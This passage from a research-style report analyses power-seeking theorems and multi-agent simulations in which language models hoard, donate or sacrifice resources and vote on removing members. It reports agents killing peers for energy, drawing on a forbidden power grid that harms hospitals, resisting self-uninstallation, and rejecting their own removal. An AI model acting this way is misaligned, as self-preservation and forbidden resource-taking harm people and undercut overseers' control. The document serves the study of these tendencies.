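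If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With *k* places to choose from, all within one step, power is *k*/(*k* + 1). Each new option adds less than the last. The third raises power by about 0.083 and the tenth by about 0.009, so even a small penalty for each option held would soon stop an agent from collecting more.

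The main theorems concern what optimal policies tend to do, and they work by counting goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simple example from Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways, and death gets the highest value in only two. Each goal that makes dying best can be turned into two others that make staying alive best, by swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's.

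Turner and colleagues show more generally that if the options available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, at least as many versions of any goal favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Shutdown is normally a single state that the agent can never leave, so most goals favour avoiding it.

The proofs require a finite, fully observable environment, an exactly optimal policy, and the right symmetry between the sets of options. The general result about avoiding shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents accumulate resources at others' expense when *γ* is close to 1.

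Real agents are never exactly optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency does not require optimality. It is enough for a decision procedure to be "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. Many procedures qualify, including choosing an ending at random, but one that always picks the same ending does not.

### Useful to have, but is it worth getting?

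Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that these arguments conflate two claims. Having more resources may be useful, but it does not follow that an agent should try to acquire them. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their goals, yet few try to become one because it would take a long time and they would likely fail. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources along the way, since doing so would slow it down.

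Turner and colleagues prove something similar themselves. In one of their examples, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3. For two thirds of randomly drawn goals, the less powerful state is the better choice because the more powerful one is a detour.

Gallow then considers an agent whose desires really are random. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one involves gathering resources. Over a series of decisions, it leans towards keeping its choices open. Suppose it is offered a new prize each day for five days. Each day it can wait or take the prize, which ends the game. The first prize has a one in five chance of being the one it most wants, so the agent has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day.

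Preferring more choices is different from preferring more resources, or even survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. For most random goals, playing is the better option because it leads to more possible choices. Comparing more options also takes more thought, which uses up energy in the Energy Society.

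In a reply to readers, Gallow adds that two biases work in opposite directions. Early moves that open up more choices belong to more of the possible plans, so a random agent is more likely to make them. However, those plans leave more to chance, and random agents slightly favour predictable outcomes. Gallow does not know which bias would be stronger in a given case.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. We could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, but then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.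 The same problem arises with stockpiles, because a warehouse offers one option or a thousand depending on whether we count its contents together or item by item.

Thorstad also denies that we can predict an agent's behaviour from what most rearrangements of its goal would favour. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of shuffling the values the person assigns to those outcomes would favour a crime, but we cannot infer from this how close the person came to committing one, because those values came from upbringing and moral learning rather than at random. Sharadin raises a different objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument for instrumental convergence relies on the idea that resources "promote" an agent's goals, and its defenders need to explain what that means.

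Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts some of this criticism but defends a core of the argument. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. An all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power may expand the agent's options in every direction, in which case almost any goal gives the agent a reason to give up something for it. That supports accepting some losses or risk to build a stockpile, but not unlimited ones.

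Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so which option an agent prefers depends on its goal. Tarsney proves this with an example that has three possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and each of the other two then has a probability of 1/2. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes prefers A, because it is certain to be satisfied there and has only a 4/5 chance in B. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers B, where its chance is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Neither position gives more power in a sense that would predict what both agents do.

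Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict little when there are many agents and none can get it. The groups in this report's simulations are closer to the second situation, and their designers specified their goals instead of drawing them at random, so it is better to ask what the stated goal requires. Agents whose goal is the group's total energy would save without any instrumental reason, because stored units count towards that total, whereas agents with a task to finish would save only what the task needs.

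A shared goal also affects when one agent's stockpile harms the others. In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can have power without taking it from anyone else. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. In a team that shares a goal and can transfer resources freely, one member's stockpile is therefore available to all. It does harm when a teammate needs it and the holder doesn't know this, can't send it or wrongly expects to need it more.

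### Capabilities that cost little to keep

A stock of energy stays small because nobody is using the energy in storage. Storing many capabilities has almost no such drawback. An agent that saves a working script, a password or a set of notes can still use everything else it has, and keeping its own copy takes nothing from its teammates.

Suppose a group has a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing a certain password, and would lose 50 units if it needed the password but didn't have it. The expected benefit of keeping the password is 0.05 units. That would not justify holding a unit of energy if doing so set the group back 1 unit, but if storing the password uses only a thousandth of a unit, an agent following the rule should keep it. The same is true of the next thousand passwords with similar odds, so an agent that applies the rule correctly can end up with a very large collection, most of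 which it will never use.

Tarsney's account of information supports the same conclusion. An agent that receives free information can always act as it would have without it, so the information never reduces its options and may add to them. The same is true of a tool the agent can ignore.

The calculation changes if we count harm to others. Suppose each stored password has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leaking, and the system's operator would lose 5,000 units if it did. The expected loss is 0.5 units, ten times the benefit. An agent would delete the password if its goal included the operator's losses, but would keep it if its goal were only the group's output. Sharing that narrower goal would not help, because every member would ignore the same loss. This is a practical reason for explicit limits on access, such as the Model Spec's ban on accumulating credentials for their own sake.

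The argument for pooling also changes when a resource can be copied. Five agents with independent energy needs still have to store 2.24 units together, but one copy of a script in a common library can serve all five. Private copies add little except a backup in case the library is lost, and each extra copy of a password is another chance for it to leak. The ordinary holding cost still applies to appointment slots, software licences and anything else that only one agent can use at a time.

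### How long the agent expects to go on

How much an agent discounts future value can determine whether it stores a resource or spends it. Suppose a unit is worth 10 now and would be worth 12 in five rounds. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the later use counts for 12 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 9.3, so the agent spends the unit now. With a factor of 0.99, it counts for about 11.4, so the agent stores it. Because the discount compounds each round, small differences in the factor lead to large differences in behaviour over many rounds.

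Impatience can destroy a resource that renews itself. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) modelled four users of a shared energy reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. They calculated what would happen if each user looked after only its own supply when total demand exceeded the maximum refill rate by 10% or 20%. Users could still protect the reserve by cutting their flexible demand or contributing surplus energy.

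| Weight on the next round (*γ*) | Average shortfall, demand 10% too high | Average shortfall, demand 20% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 36% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0% |

The shortfall is measured from the level at which the reserve refills fastest. With a factor of 0.95 or more, self-interested users kept the reserve healthy because each would need it later. So did a planner who maximised the whole group's service at 0.95. Patience was therefore enough in this model, even without a shared objective. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put language models in the same setting, and the models behaved more like the impatient users.

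Short-sighted agents may still gather some resources. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that such agents may accumulate power that is useful almost immediately, while far-sighted agents build up power for the long term. An agent that considers only the next step has no reason to prefer a place with more exits unless the place itself is better.

Uncertainty about when the task will end works much like discounting. If there is a 10% chance of stopping after each round, a payoff next round counts for 90% as much as the same payoff now, and the task lasts ten rounds on average. If the chance is 1%, it lasts a hundred on average. A unit worth 10 now and 12 next round is worth keeping only if the chance of another round is above about 83%. An agent that estimates the chance at 80% spends the unit, while one that estimates it at 90% saves it, and both estimates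 may be reasonable. Agents that are copies of each other may all make the same estimate, so the whole group either runs down its stock or builds it up.

Storing a resource can also make sense when a task will probably end soon, if there is a small chance that it will continue for a very long time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the task will end this round and a 10% chance that it will last long enough for a stored unit to save 200. The expected saving is 20, so the agent should keep the unit rather than use it now for a certain saving of 10. Nine times out of ten, the task will end with the unit unused. An observer who saw only the leftovers would suspect hoarding, even though the agent made the better choice given what it knew.

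## Do language-model agents spend their own survival on the group?

In the Energy Society, agents with the shared objective gave energy to teammates that had run out, and some of the donors then ran out themselves. In the main experiment, the same models gave nothing away when each agent had to maximise its own energy. This is the most direct evidence so far that a shared objective can lead language models to sacrifice themselves. However, the gifts probably left the group with less energy.

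### Who gave and who received

Hansen and colleagues used three models of about four billion parameters each (Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Qwen3.5-4B) and two larger ones, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each call to a model used energy according to the formula

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens therefore used 30 units for a small model and 45 for the largest. The larger models also tended to write more.

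A run lasted 30 rounds, and each round offered twelve exam questions: four easy (200 units each), four medium (500) and four hard (800). A wrong answer earned nothing. At the start of each round, every agent recommended an action for each member of the group, including itself. Each agent then chose separately whether to try a question, donate or do nothing. Agents could see one another's energy, size and five most recent results.

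Hansen and colleagues ran both versions with the same five random seeds, so the agents faced the same questions under either objective. Each pair in the table lists the figure for the individual objective first and the shared objective second.

| Agent | Runs in which it ran out | Average rounds active | Donations as a share of its actions | Energy earned per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0% / 40% | 30.0 / 23.8 | 0% / 29% | 1.39 / 0.71 |
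| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 0% / 0% | 30.0 / 30.0 | 0% / 3% | 1.13 / 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% / 20% | 30.0 / 28.8 | 0% / 9% | 1.42 / 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 100% | 14.0 / 19.2 | 0% / 13% | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% / 100% | 5.2 / 10.4 | 0% / 0% | 0.38 / 0.36 |

Judging by these shares, Gemma made about 35 of the roughly 65 donations under the shared objective. The two largest models received 59 of the donations, and no other agent received more than three. Even Qwen3-8B, which ran out of energy in every run, used 13% of its actions to give energy away.

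Gemma sometimes lost many active rounds by giving. The mean and spread of its active rounds fit only one pattern across the five runs, with Gemma lasting all 30 rounds in three runs, 18 in one and 11 in another. Teammates could revive a deactivated donor, but they rarely revived the small models.

It is harder to say whether Gemma knowingly gave up its own operation. Its prompt explained deactivation, but it may have thought it was giving away a safe amount and then failed a few questions in a row. To tell which happened, we would need to know how much energy it had left after each gift and what it expected to earn next. Hansen and colleagues conclude that Gemma and Qwen3.5-4B "appear willing" to take on more risk when they believe it helps the group.

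### Did the gifts raise the total?

A gift raises the total only if the recipient earns more with the energy than the donor would have. The two main recipients were the agents least likely to do this. With the individual objective, Qwen3-8B earned 0.55 units for each unit it used and Qwen3.5-9B earned 0.38, so their work reduced the total on average. A unit left unused in Gemma's account would have kept its full value. A particular gift might still have raised the total, for example by letting Qwen3-8B answer a hard question, but on average these sacrifices look wasted.

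The drop in the donors' efficiency is probably weaker evidence for this than it seems, because part of it comes from how efficiency is calculated. Hansen and colleagues divide the energy an agent earns from questions, excluding donations received, by the energy it spends. They attribute the donors' lower efficiency to "high energy expenditure on donations", so donations made evidently count as spending. An agent that earns 300 units and uses 200 on tokens has a ratio of 1.5. If it also gives 200 to a teammate, its ratio falls to 0.75, although it is no worse at answering questions and the group has lost no energy.

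Gemma's figures fit this explanation. Its recorded spending rose from 127 units a round to 196 under the shared objective, even though it answered fewer questions. In the variant where no agent donated, its spending was almost identical under the two goals. If its token use also stayed the same in the main experiment, the extra spending came from gifts, at about 240 units each. Excluding them would raise its ratio from 0.71 to about 1.10, so counting gifts as spending would explain more than half of the fall from 1.39.

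We can avoid the problem by calculating what the agents earned from questions. An agent's efficiency multiplied by its spending gives its earnings, whether or not spending includes gifts. The next table applies this to the published averages, and the results are rough because multiplying averages is not the same as adding up the earnings in each run.

| Version | Gemma's donations, shared objective | Rounds active, all five agents, individual / shared | Estimated earnings per run, individual / shared |
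|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 29% of actions | 109 / 112 | 18,200 / 14,200 |
| Same token price for all sizes | 0% | 150 / 150 | 27,600 / 26,400 |
| No discussion | 13% | 133 / 143 | 21,200 / 23,000 |
| No memory | 16% | 117 / 116 | 20,300 / 15,500 |
| Six questions a round instead of twelve | 24% | 106 / 108 | 15,900 / 14,700 |

In the main experiment, groups with the shared objective earned about 22% less. The gifts kept the two large models active for about ten extra rounds per run, but the small models lost about seven. The group gained only about three rounds overall, and activity shifted from more productive agents to less productive ones. Donors also had to skip a question each time they gave.

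The shared objective probably lowered the total that the agents were asked to maximise. Lower token use could in principle have made up for the lost earnings. Recorded spending includes gifts, so the larger the gifts were, the less energy the agents used on tokens. But the two kinds of group would have ended with equal totals only if the average gift had exceeded 500 units, about twice what Gemma's spending suggests.

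### What changed the giving

When each token used the same small amount of energy for every model, no agent ran out, so none donated. The agents seem to have donated to revive teammates, rather than to maximise the total by moving energy to whoever could use it best. That would explain why so much of it went to the two agents that used it worst. Donations also depended on the goal. Under the individual objective, the same large models ran out too, but the others left them inactive.

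The shared goal had the words "TOTAL" and "ALL" in capitals, which may have encouraged the models to help one another regardless of any calculation. Testing the same goal in plainer words would help separate the effect of the wording from the effect of calculation.

Removing the discussion reduced Gemma's donations by more than half. This may be partly because a round without discussion uses less energy, so fewer agents needed reviving, and partly because the agents lost the chance to ask for help. With discussion, agents sometimes recommended that others donate to them, even when everyone had an individual objective.

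This was also the only version in which groups with the shared objective earned more. The difference came mainly from Qwen3-8B, which stayed active throughout and earned 1.26 units for each unit it spent. Reviving a teammate that earns more than it spends can make sense. With only five runs for each goal, though, Qwen3-8B's result may have been due to chance.

Without memory, agents could not see the results of their own or others' earlier attempts. They chose hard questions much more often, and under the shared objective every agent ran out in at least one run. But Gemma donated less than it had in the main experiment, so seeing the large models' poor record there had evidently not discouraged it from donating.

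Halving the number of questions made Gemma's position worse, and it ran out of units in three of the five runs. Nemotron and Qwen3.5-4B still earned about 1.3 units for each unit they spent, even with gifts counted as spending. Qwen3.5-4B donated in 13% of its actions and never ran out, so an agent can give quite a lot without risking its own operation.

In a final variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total, all under the individual objective. An agent that sabotaged a question could not attempt one itself that round, so the other models' restraint is not necessarily evidence of concern for the group.

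Agents could also take risks for the group by trying harder questions. In five of the six versions, hard questions made up a larger share of attempts under the shared objective. Nemotron's share rose by 18 percentage points across the versions, and it often failed these questions, which lowered its efficiency in the main experiment. If Nemotron was trying to help, it was another agent that accepted a loss without much benefit to the group.

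### Small losses in a crowded city

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* tested many more agents, but they had much less to lose. The paper adapts the economist Thomas Schelling's model of how people choose neighbourhoods. In each simulation, 225 copies of one language model are spread across nine blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's personal reward is 1 if its block is exactly half full, 0.9 if it is 60% full and 0.8 if it is 40% full, so agents that pursue only their own reward tend to crowd together.

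The collective reward is the sum of all personal rewards and is highest when every block has 25 agents. The prompt describes both rewards and lets each agent decide how much weight to give them, so the objective is neither purely individual nor purely shared.

One agent running on DeepSeek-R1 left a block of 26 for a block of 23, which lowered its own reward from 0.98 to 0.96. The 25 agents it left behind gained 0.02 each, and the 23 it joined gained 0.04 each. The collective reward therefore rose by 1.40 (0.50 + 0.92 − 0.02). An agent running on OpenAI's o1-mini instead gained 0.02 for itself with a move that lowered the collective reward by 1.44.

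The six models differed sharply in how often they acted altruistically, which the researchers defined as raising the collective reward without raising the agent's own. Altruistic actions made up 54% of all actions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52% for DeepSeek-R1, 31% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and less than 1% for o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. The three more altruistic models reached the best possible arrangement, while o1-mini and o3-mini settled at about 86% of the maximum reward.

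These percentages may represent very few decisions. Gemini's is consistent with 7 altruistic moves out of 13, and DeepSeek-R1's with 14 out of 27. Such small totals are plausible because the city needed little rearranging. In one logged run, the collective reward started at 210.4 out of a possible 225, and about ten well-chosen moves would have raised it to the maximum.

The losses were also small and brief. One round after its move, the DeepSeek-R1 agent had a reward of 1, more than it had started with. Some of the actions counted as altruistic left the agent's own reward unchanged. The study shows that some models will accept a slight loss for a larger collective gain, but it does not show that they would give up their ability to act.

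A city can be perfectly balanced even if most of its residents are not altruistic. *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018) simulates a similar city with two kinds of simple rule-following agents. Egoists moved only if they gained, and altruists moved only if the total for all residents rose. The altruists left crowded blocks and gathered in a sparse one until it was full enough to attract egoists. The altruists then moved on and did the same elsewhere.

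Jensen and colleagues found that the share of altruists needed to bring the whole city to its best arrangement is roughly one divided by the number of blocks, or about 11% for nine blocks. Their reward function differs somewhat from the one in the language-model study, so this is only a guide. Still, because a few altruists could produce the best arrangement, the agents' individual moves are better evidence of altruism than the final map.

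Some differences between models were more stable than others. Across three versions of the prompt without a message board, Gemini's altruistic share stayed between 41% and 54%, while o3-mini's stayed at zero. When agents could post messages for everyone to read, the altruistic share under the main prompt rose from zero to 23% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 31% to 6% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Agents without a shared goal

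*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* gives agents no goal in most of its experiments. Their prompt lists the rules, including that an agent can kill another to take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere.

GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had six trials, with GPT-4o attacking in five. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%.

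In this test, an attack and a complete sacrifice both leave one agent with about 40 units of energy, enough to wait about 40 steps instead of 20. A pair whose shared goal was to keep one agent running for as long as possible would want this result. An attack differs from a sacrifice in which agent makes the decision and for whose benefit.

Another experiment did give the agents a task, fetching treasure from the north. Seven of the eight models always complied when the route was safe. When the route crossed poison that the prompt said would soon kill the agent, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that refused may have been protecting themselves, or they may have reasoned that they couldn't collect any treasure if they died.

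An agent's willingness to make a sacrifice seems to depend on what the sacrifice is for, so a single "survival instinct" does not explain these results well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials, yet always walked into the poison when told to fetch the treasure. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy with another agent but usually refused to risk itself for the task.

*SurvAIval* (2026) found something similar in agents that use tools. When agents acted to preserve themselves, they cited consequences for themselves 37% of the time, the task 30%, and other people 19%. One coding agent, asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory, showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. Stated reasons don't prove motives, but here the behaviour changed along with the reasons.

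In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) did give agents an individual goal. Their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, placed four copies of one model in a shared environment and told each that its primary goal was to survive for 13 rounds. Agents used one unit of power a round and shut down permanently if they ran out. In the scarcest version, each started with 10 units and needed 12.5. A shared battery held another 10, so all four could survive if each took 2.5.

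Agents could also take 10 units at a time from a power grid that supplied hospitals and homes, although the prompt said this was forbidden and harmed people. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid 36 times per run on average, and all its agents survived. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it only once in ten runs, and 45% of its agents survived. Its agents emptied the battery, and they could all have survived if they had divided the power evenly.

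Mohammadi and Yavari tested eleven models and reported almost no cooperation. In the version with the scarcest resources, eight models never transferred power to another agent. GPT-4o-mini transferred power most often, at 1.6 times per run.

This is limited evidence about self-sacrifice. All four agents started 2.5 units short, so none had anything to spare unless it took more than its share of the battery. An agent that took 5 units could have given half away and still survived. The missing behaviour was therefore mostly taking only a fair share or returning a surplus, and neither would have put the agent's own operation at risk. The agents also had to meet at a particular table to transfer power, and the prompt warned them not to waste turns talking.

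The models' reluctance to transfer power also depended on the prompt's wording. Mohammadi and Yavari added two statements to the prompt, one saying that the agent feels guilt after using the grid and another saying that it feels satisfaction and connection when power changes hands. Under scarcity, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from no transfers to 5.5 per run. With ample power, Qwen2.5-72B went from none to 19.4 per run, even though every agent already had more than it needed.

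### Why the contrast is hard to interpret

These results could mean that agents help one another when they share a goal and fight or ignore one another when they don't. The comparison is fair within the Energy Society, because only the goal sentence changed. Comparing the Energy Society with the other simulations is much less reliable, because none of its five models appears in the Sugarscape-style study or DECIDE-SIM, and deactivation is permanent in both of those.

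The simulations also differ in what a gift can achieve. A recipient in the Energy Society can go back to earning, while one in the two-agent test without food can only last a little longer at the donor's expense. Agents in that test can also kill for energy, which is impossible in the Energy Society, so the test's high attack rates have no counterpart there.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in most of the two-agent trials in the Sugarscape-style study, but it never transferred power in the standard version of DECIDE-SIM, whether power was scarce or plentiful. Neither study gave it a shared objective, so that can't be why its behavior differed. DECIDE-SIM told it to survive and made transfers less convenient, and either alone could explain the difference.

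An agent can help another without a shared objective, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. In the migration study, o3-mini made no altruistic moves under the main prompt, even though it could see the collective reward. None of these experiments combined a shared objective with permanent deactivation, so it remains unknown whether Gemma would have been as generous if it could not have been revived.

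## Will agents vote to remove a member, or themselves?

In the Energy Society, each agent decided for itself whether to risk running out of energy, and its teammates could revive it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied groups in which removal is permanent and requires a majority vote. The agents often drafted laws to remove members but rejected nearly all of these laws, even when the lake could not feed everyone. However, their votes depended heavily on what information the ballot showed and on a short note at the top.

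### Five agents and one lake

Rehm's simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, builds on GovSim, an earlier simulation of a shared fishery. Five copies of a language model share one lake and fish in it for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. An agent needs seven units of fish a round. If it catches less, it makes up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good.

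After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove a member. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the game and reports any errors to its author, who gets two chances to fix them. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of each valid law and a preview of its immediate effects, including the name of anyone it would remove. A law that wins a majority takes effect and runs again every round.

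The lake can supply half its capacity each round indefinitely, because the other half doubles and refills it. Five agents need 35 units. Rehm compared groups with and without laws at three levels of scarcity, using eight models with five random seeds each, for a total of 40 runs per version. A run succeeded if the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Deliberate removals did not count as failures.

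| Scarcity | Final capacity | Sustainable catch | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-rule seems to have helped under abundance. Rehm paired runs with and without laws by model and seed. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in three only the group without them did. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if laws had no effect, is .035. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to .211, so the improvement could be luck. Under fatal scarcity, only one in 40 groups with laws succeeded.

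### Why waiting is so costly

At a capacity of 56, four agents can take 28 units a round indefinitely. Five agents take 35, which leaves 21 units. These double to 42, enough to sustain only three agents. After another round, 7 units are left and double to 14, enough for only one. Two rounds of delay therefore reduce the number of agents the lake can sustain from four to one.

An agent that cared only about the group's total rounds of activity would want someone to leave immediately, even if it had to be the one to go. The remaining four agents could then have 12 rounds each, or 48 in all, while five that carried on as before would have only two rounds each before the lake was nearly empty. In the actual game, the lake starts at 100 and shrinks to 56 by the fourth round, so the group has a little time to act.

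The results fit this arithmetic. Groups succeeded in all seven runs where they first removed a member in the first three rounds, but in only one of the six where the first removal came in the second half of the game. Rehm points out that healthier groups may also have passed laws faster, so early removal may not fully explain their success.

### Reasoning, a treasury and a dictator

Rehm tried three changes under fatal scarcity. The first was extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. This raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 runs in 40, and all 11 successful groups had removed members. The agents drafted only slightly more removal laws (156, up from 147) but passed 30% of them, up from 3%.

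The groups also seem to have lost more members than necessary. Fifteen of the 40 groups with extended reasoning had survivors at the end, 33 in total. That is about two per group, although the lake could have fed four.

The second change started groups with a treasury of 100 units. It also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members, and removal laws fell to 49 of 824 proposals. If five agents keep the lake full, they fall 7 units short in each of the last nine rounds, or up to 63 units in total. A stock of 100 is therefore a reasonable buffer, and it largely removed the need to decide who should go.

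The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the treasury, and only three of the eight models succeeded. Qwen 3.5 Flash did so in all five runs, but in none of the five with extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 Nano produced no valid proposals. Mistral Small 4 passed a law that added money to poor agents' accounts without deducting it from the treasury, so the simulation reversed the payments each time.

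Rehm also let one agent in each group enact laws without a vote. These dictators enacted all 32 removal laws, but only 15% of groups succeeded, which is not a statistically significant improvement. One reason may be that dictators passed only about three laws per run, compared with nearly 11 in the groups with extended reasoning. The simulation also did not allow dictators to be removed, even by themselves.

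### Laws that agents wrote and then rejected

Across all three levels of scarcity, 17% of the laws proposed in the ordinary voting groups had a preview that named someone for removal. Apart from catch limits and welfare measures, no kind of law was proposed more often, but only 1.6% of these removal laws passed, the lowest rate of any kind.

Of the 701 laws agents drafted that could remove members, 689 named no agent in the code and instead used a rule, such as keeping the first few agents on a list. The agent that wrote a law often learned from the preview that the law would remove it. Without extended reasoning, agents under fatal scarcity voted for their own law 66% of the time when it removed others and 19% of the time when it removed the agents themselves. With extended reasoning, the figures were 94% and 39%.

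Self-interest does not explain all the rejections. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for laws that would remove them 6% of the time, but they voted for laws that would remove only other members just 18% of the time. Many of these laws were also drastic, as 91 of the 118 would have removed at least two members at once.

One of those 91 passed, in a group running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. About halfway through the run, with the stock below 28 units, an agent proposed a law that would remove four of the five members, including itself. Three of those four voted for it, and it passed 3–2. The remaining agent reached the end, the only success among the 40 ordinary voting groups under fatal scarcity.

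These three votes are the study's clearest example of self-sacrifice in actual play, because the agents were told in the preview that they would be removed, and the law was meant to save the fishery. The selection was less fair than the lottery described in the law, because the code ranked agents by how long they had been active. All five had been active equally long, so who stayed depended on their order in the list.

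### Naming the victim and putting off the removal

Some removal laws take effect only if the stock later falls below a threshold. Their previews don't name anyone, and agents in the live games passed them more often. To find out why, Rehm varied the threshold in one such law so that it removed an agent either immediately or only once the stock fell to 10 units. Eight models voted on each version in separate calls, outside the game.

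Agents approved the law 8% of the time when the preview named a victim and 55% of the time when the removal was deferred, with all three levels of scarcity combined. Under fatal scarcity alone, the figures were 18% and 55%.

Two thirds of the reasons the models gave for their votes on the deferred law mentioned the removal, so they had not overlooked it. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, 80% of the reasons mentioned it, and approval fell to 4% for the immediate removal and 35% for the deferred one.

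Another experiment separately varied the timing and whether the ballot named the member at risk. When the ballot gave no name, a careful reader could still work out who it was from the other details.

| | Another agent at risk, unnamed / named | Voter at risk, unnamed / named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 16% / 15% | 14% / 4% |
| Deferred removal | 56% / 51% | 54% / 15% |

Overall, deferring a removal affected votes more than naming the member to be removed. Naming mattered mainly when the voter was the one named, which suggests that the models were protecting themselves more than reacting to an identifiable victim. The effect of deferral varied by model. When no member was named, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved every deferred removal and no immediate ones, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected almost all of both.

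A deferred removal is also less certain, and that alone could make it more acceptable. In the live games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim but only 24 of the 66 that did not. The deferred law in the experiment also would not have helped the group much, because a lake with 10 units can sustain a catch of five a round, which is less than one agent needs. A vote for that law therefore shows that a model will accept a distant risk of removal, which is easier than accepting removal in time to save the others.

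### One note at the top of the ballot

Rehm also collected 5,760 votes on a simpler law that immediately removed one named agent, either the voter or a peer. In the fatal version, the lake's capacity stays at 56 units for 12 rounds. It can yield at most 364 units, with 28 in each of the first 11 rounds and all 56 in the last. Five agents need 420 units and four need 336, so four can survive but five cannot, and this is written explicitly on the ballot.

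Some ballots began with an extra note. The first two columns of results combine all levels of scarcity.

| Note | Approves removing a peer | Approves own removal | Approves own removal, fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 34% |
| Duty to the community | 56% | 51% | 91% |
| Self-interest | 63% | 1% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 40% | 8% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5% | 14% |
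| Duty, and the removed agent will not survive | 50% | 32% | 74% |

The note on duty made the models much more willing to leave but hardly changed their willingness to remove a peer. The note on self-interest made them slightly more willing to remove a peer and almost entirely unwilling to leave.

Telling the agents that the removed member would die lowered approval of removing a peer by an average of 10 percentage points, and by more than that in only three of the eight models. Telling them that the member would leave unharmed and find other work barely changed the vote. Rehm takes this as evidence that concern about harm to a peer has little influence on these decisions. However, the models may have already assumed that removal was fatal, since they were told on the ballot that agents needed fish to survive and that the removal was permanent.

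The due-process note had a larger effect, lowering approval of a peer's removal by 28 points on average. Approval fell in every model. Under the note, a group could remove an agent only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The proposed law met none of these conditions, so voting for it broke the rules. The models may simply have been following the stated procedure, so the larger effect does not show that they cared more about fairness than about a peer's death.

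Voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots with every note. The ballot asked whether they saw any morally relevant cost at all, so this is weaker evidence of moral awareness than it seems. In the experiment with deferred removal, voters reported a concern on 39% to 48% of ballots even for versions of the law that protected the agent instead of removing it.

### A disposition or a response to wording?

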